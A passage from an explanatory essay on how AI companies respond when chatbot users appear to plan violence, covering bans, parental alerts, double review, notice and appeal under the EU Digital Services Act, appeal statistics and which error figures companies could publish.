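OpenAI has been adding such intermediate steps. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may also notify the parent about signs of acute distress, without sharing the conversation.

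A step that looks mild can still do harm. For a teenager with a violent father, a message to the parents may be worse than a call from a social worker. A ban can also backfire, because the user may lose a source of calming advice and the company can no longer see what the user is doing. Van Rootselaar's ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. When a company bans a user for violence, it would make sense to require someone to decide, and record, whether anyone outside the company needs to know.

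For the most serious responses, the company can require two reviewers to agree without seeing each other's answers. In the example of 10 million people, a second reviewer as accurate as the first would cut the number of innocent people reported from 100 to about 1, and the number of planners reported from 81 to 73. Real reviewers share training and prejudices, so the gain would be smaller. A company might still reasonably accept this trade before sending police to someone's home, but it would be a bad trade before showing someone a crisis line.

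### Notice and appeal

Whoever acts on a verdict should normally tell the person flagged what the evaluator found, what the organisation did about it and how to object. Sometimes this has to wait, for example when telling a man might prompt him to hide a gun or attack the person who is afraid of him. The delay should have an end date, and somebody senior should have to justify any extension.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to report on their use of automated moderation, as OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains. It also lets users challenge certain moderation decisions, either through the company's own complaints procedure or through out-of-court dispute settlement. These rights help someone who has lost an account, but not someone who has been reported to the police. The Act also requires hosting services to inform the authorities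 when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though it isn't clear how far this covers private conversations with a chatbot.

The second reviewer is more valuable than an appeal when the consequence is irreversible, because an appeal can restore an account but can't undo a police visit or 54 days in custody. An appeal is still worth having, because a successful one should oblige the company to tell the police that the report was wrong. Otherwise the mistake may stay in police files and count against the person later.

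Appeals also provide evidence about errors, though it is easy to misread. Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for bans of all kinds, most of them presumably unrelated to violence. From January to June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. It reversed about 11% of the bans that people appealed, but only 0.4% of all bans.

The true error rate is probably between 0.4% and 11%. The 0.4% figure leaves out everyone who was wrongly banned and didn't appeal. The 11% figure is probably too high for bans in general, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. If it did apply to all bans, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. To find the true rate, the company would have to recheck a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed.

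### Publishing the errors

OpenAI's published figures are much less informative about violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests for user data (146 for the content of conversations in the first half of 2026, and 28 in emergencies) and of reports about child safety (126,597), but not the number of people reported for planning violence. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't said which figures it will include.

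For outsiders to judge its threshold, a company would need to publish at least how many people its software flagged, how many of them its staff reviewed, how many it reported, and what the police found. For the invented screen, it would publish 10,090 flags, all reviewed, 181 reports and 81 real plans. These figures are too large to identify anyone. If a small country had only three reports, the company could publish a range or combine several years.

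The 19 missed planners are harder to count, because a company learns about a miss only if the person attacks somebody and investigators find the account. The company can estimate the number by having staff reread a random sample of the cases its reviewers cleared. Rereading a sample of unflagged conversations would reveal almost nothing, since only 10 of nearly 10 million unflagged users are planning anything, and it would invade the privacy of people nobody suspected. Planting artificial conversations in the system is a better test of the screen.

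Correct reports are difficult to count too. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or the person may never have intended one. How good any threshold looks depends on whether such cases are counted as successes or false alarms. The Florida case is easier to classify because the woman had kept the messages the man sent her. Companies should therefore ask the police whether they found independent evidence of a plan, such as a weapon or threats to the victim, and publish the number of reports that led to none.
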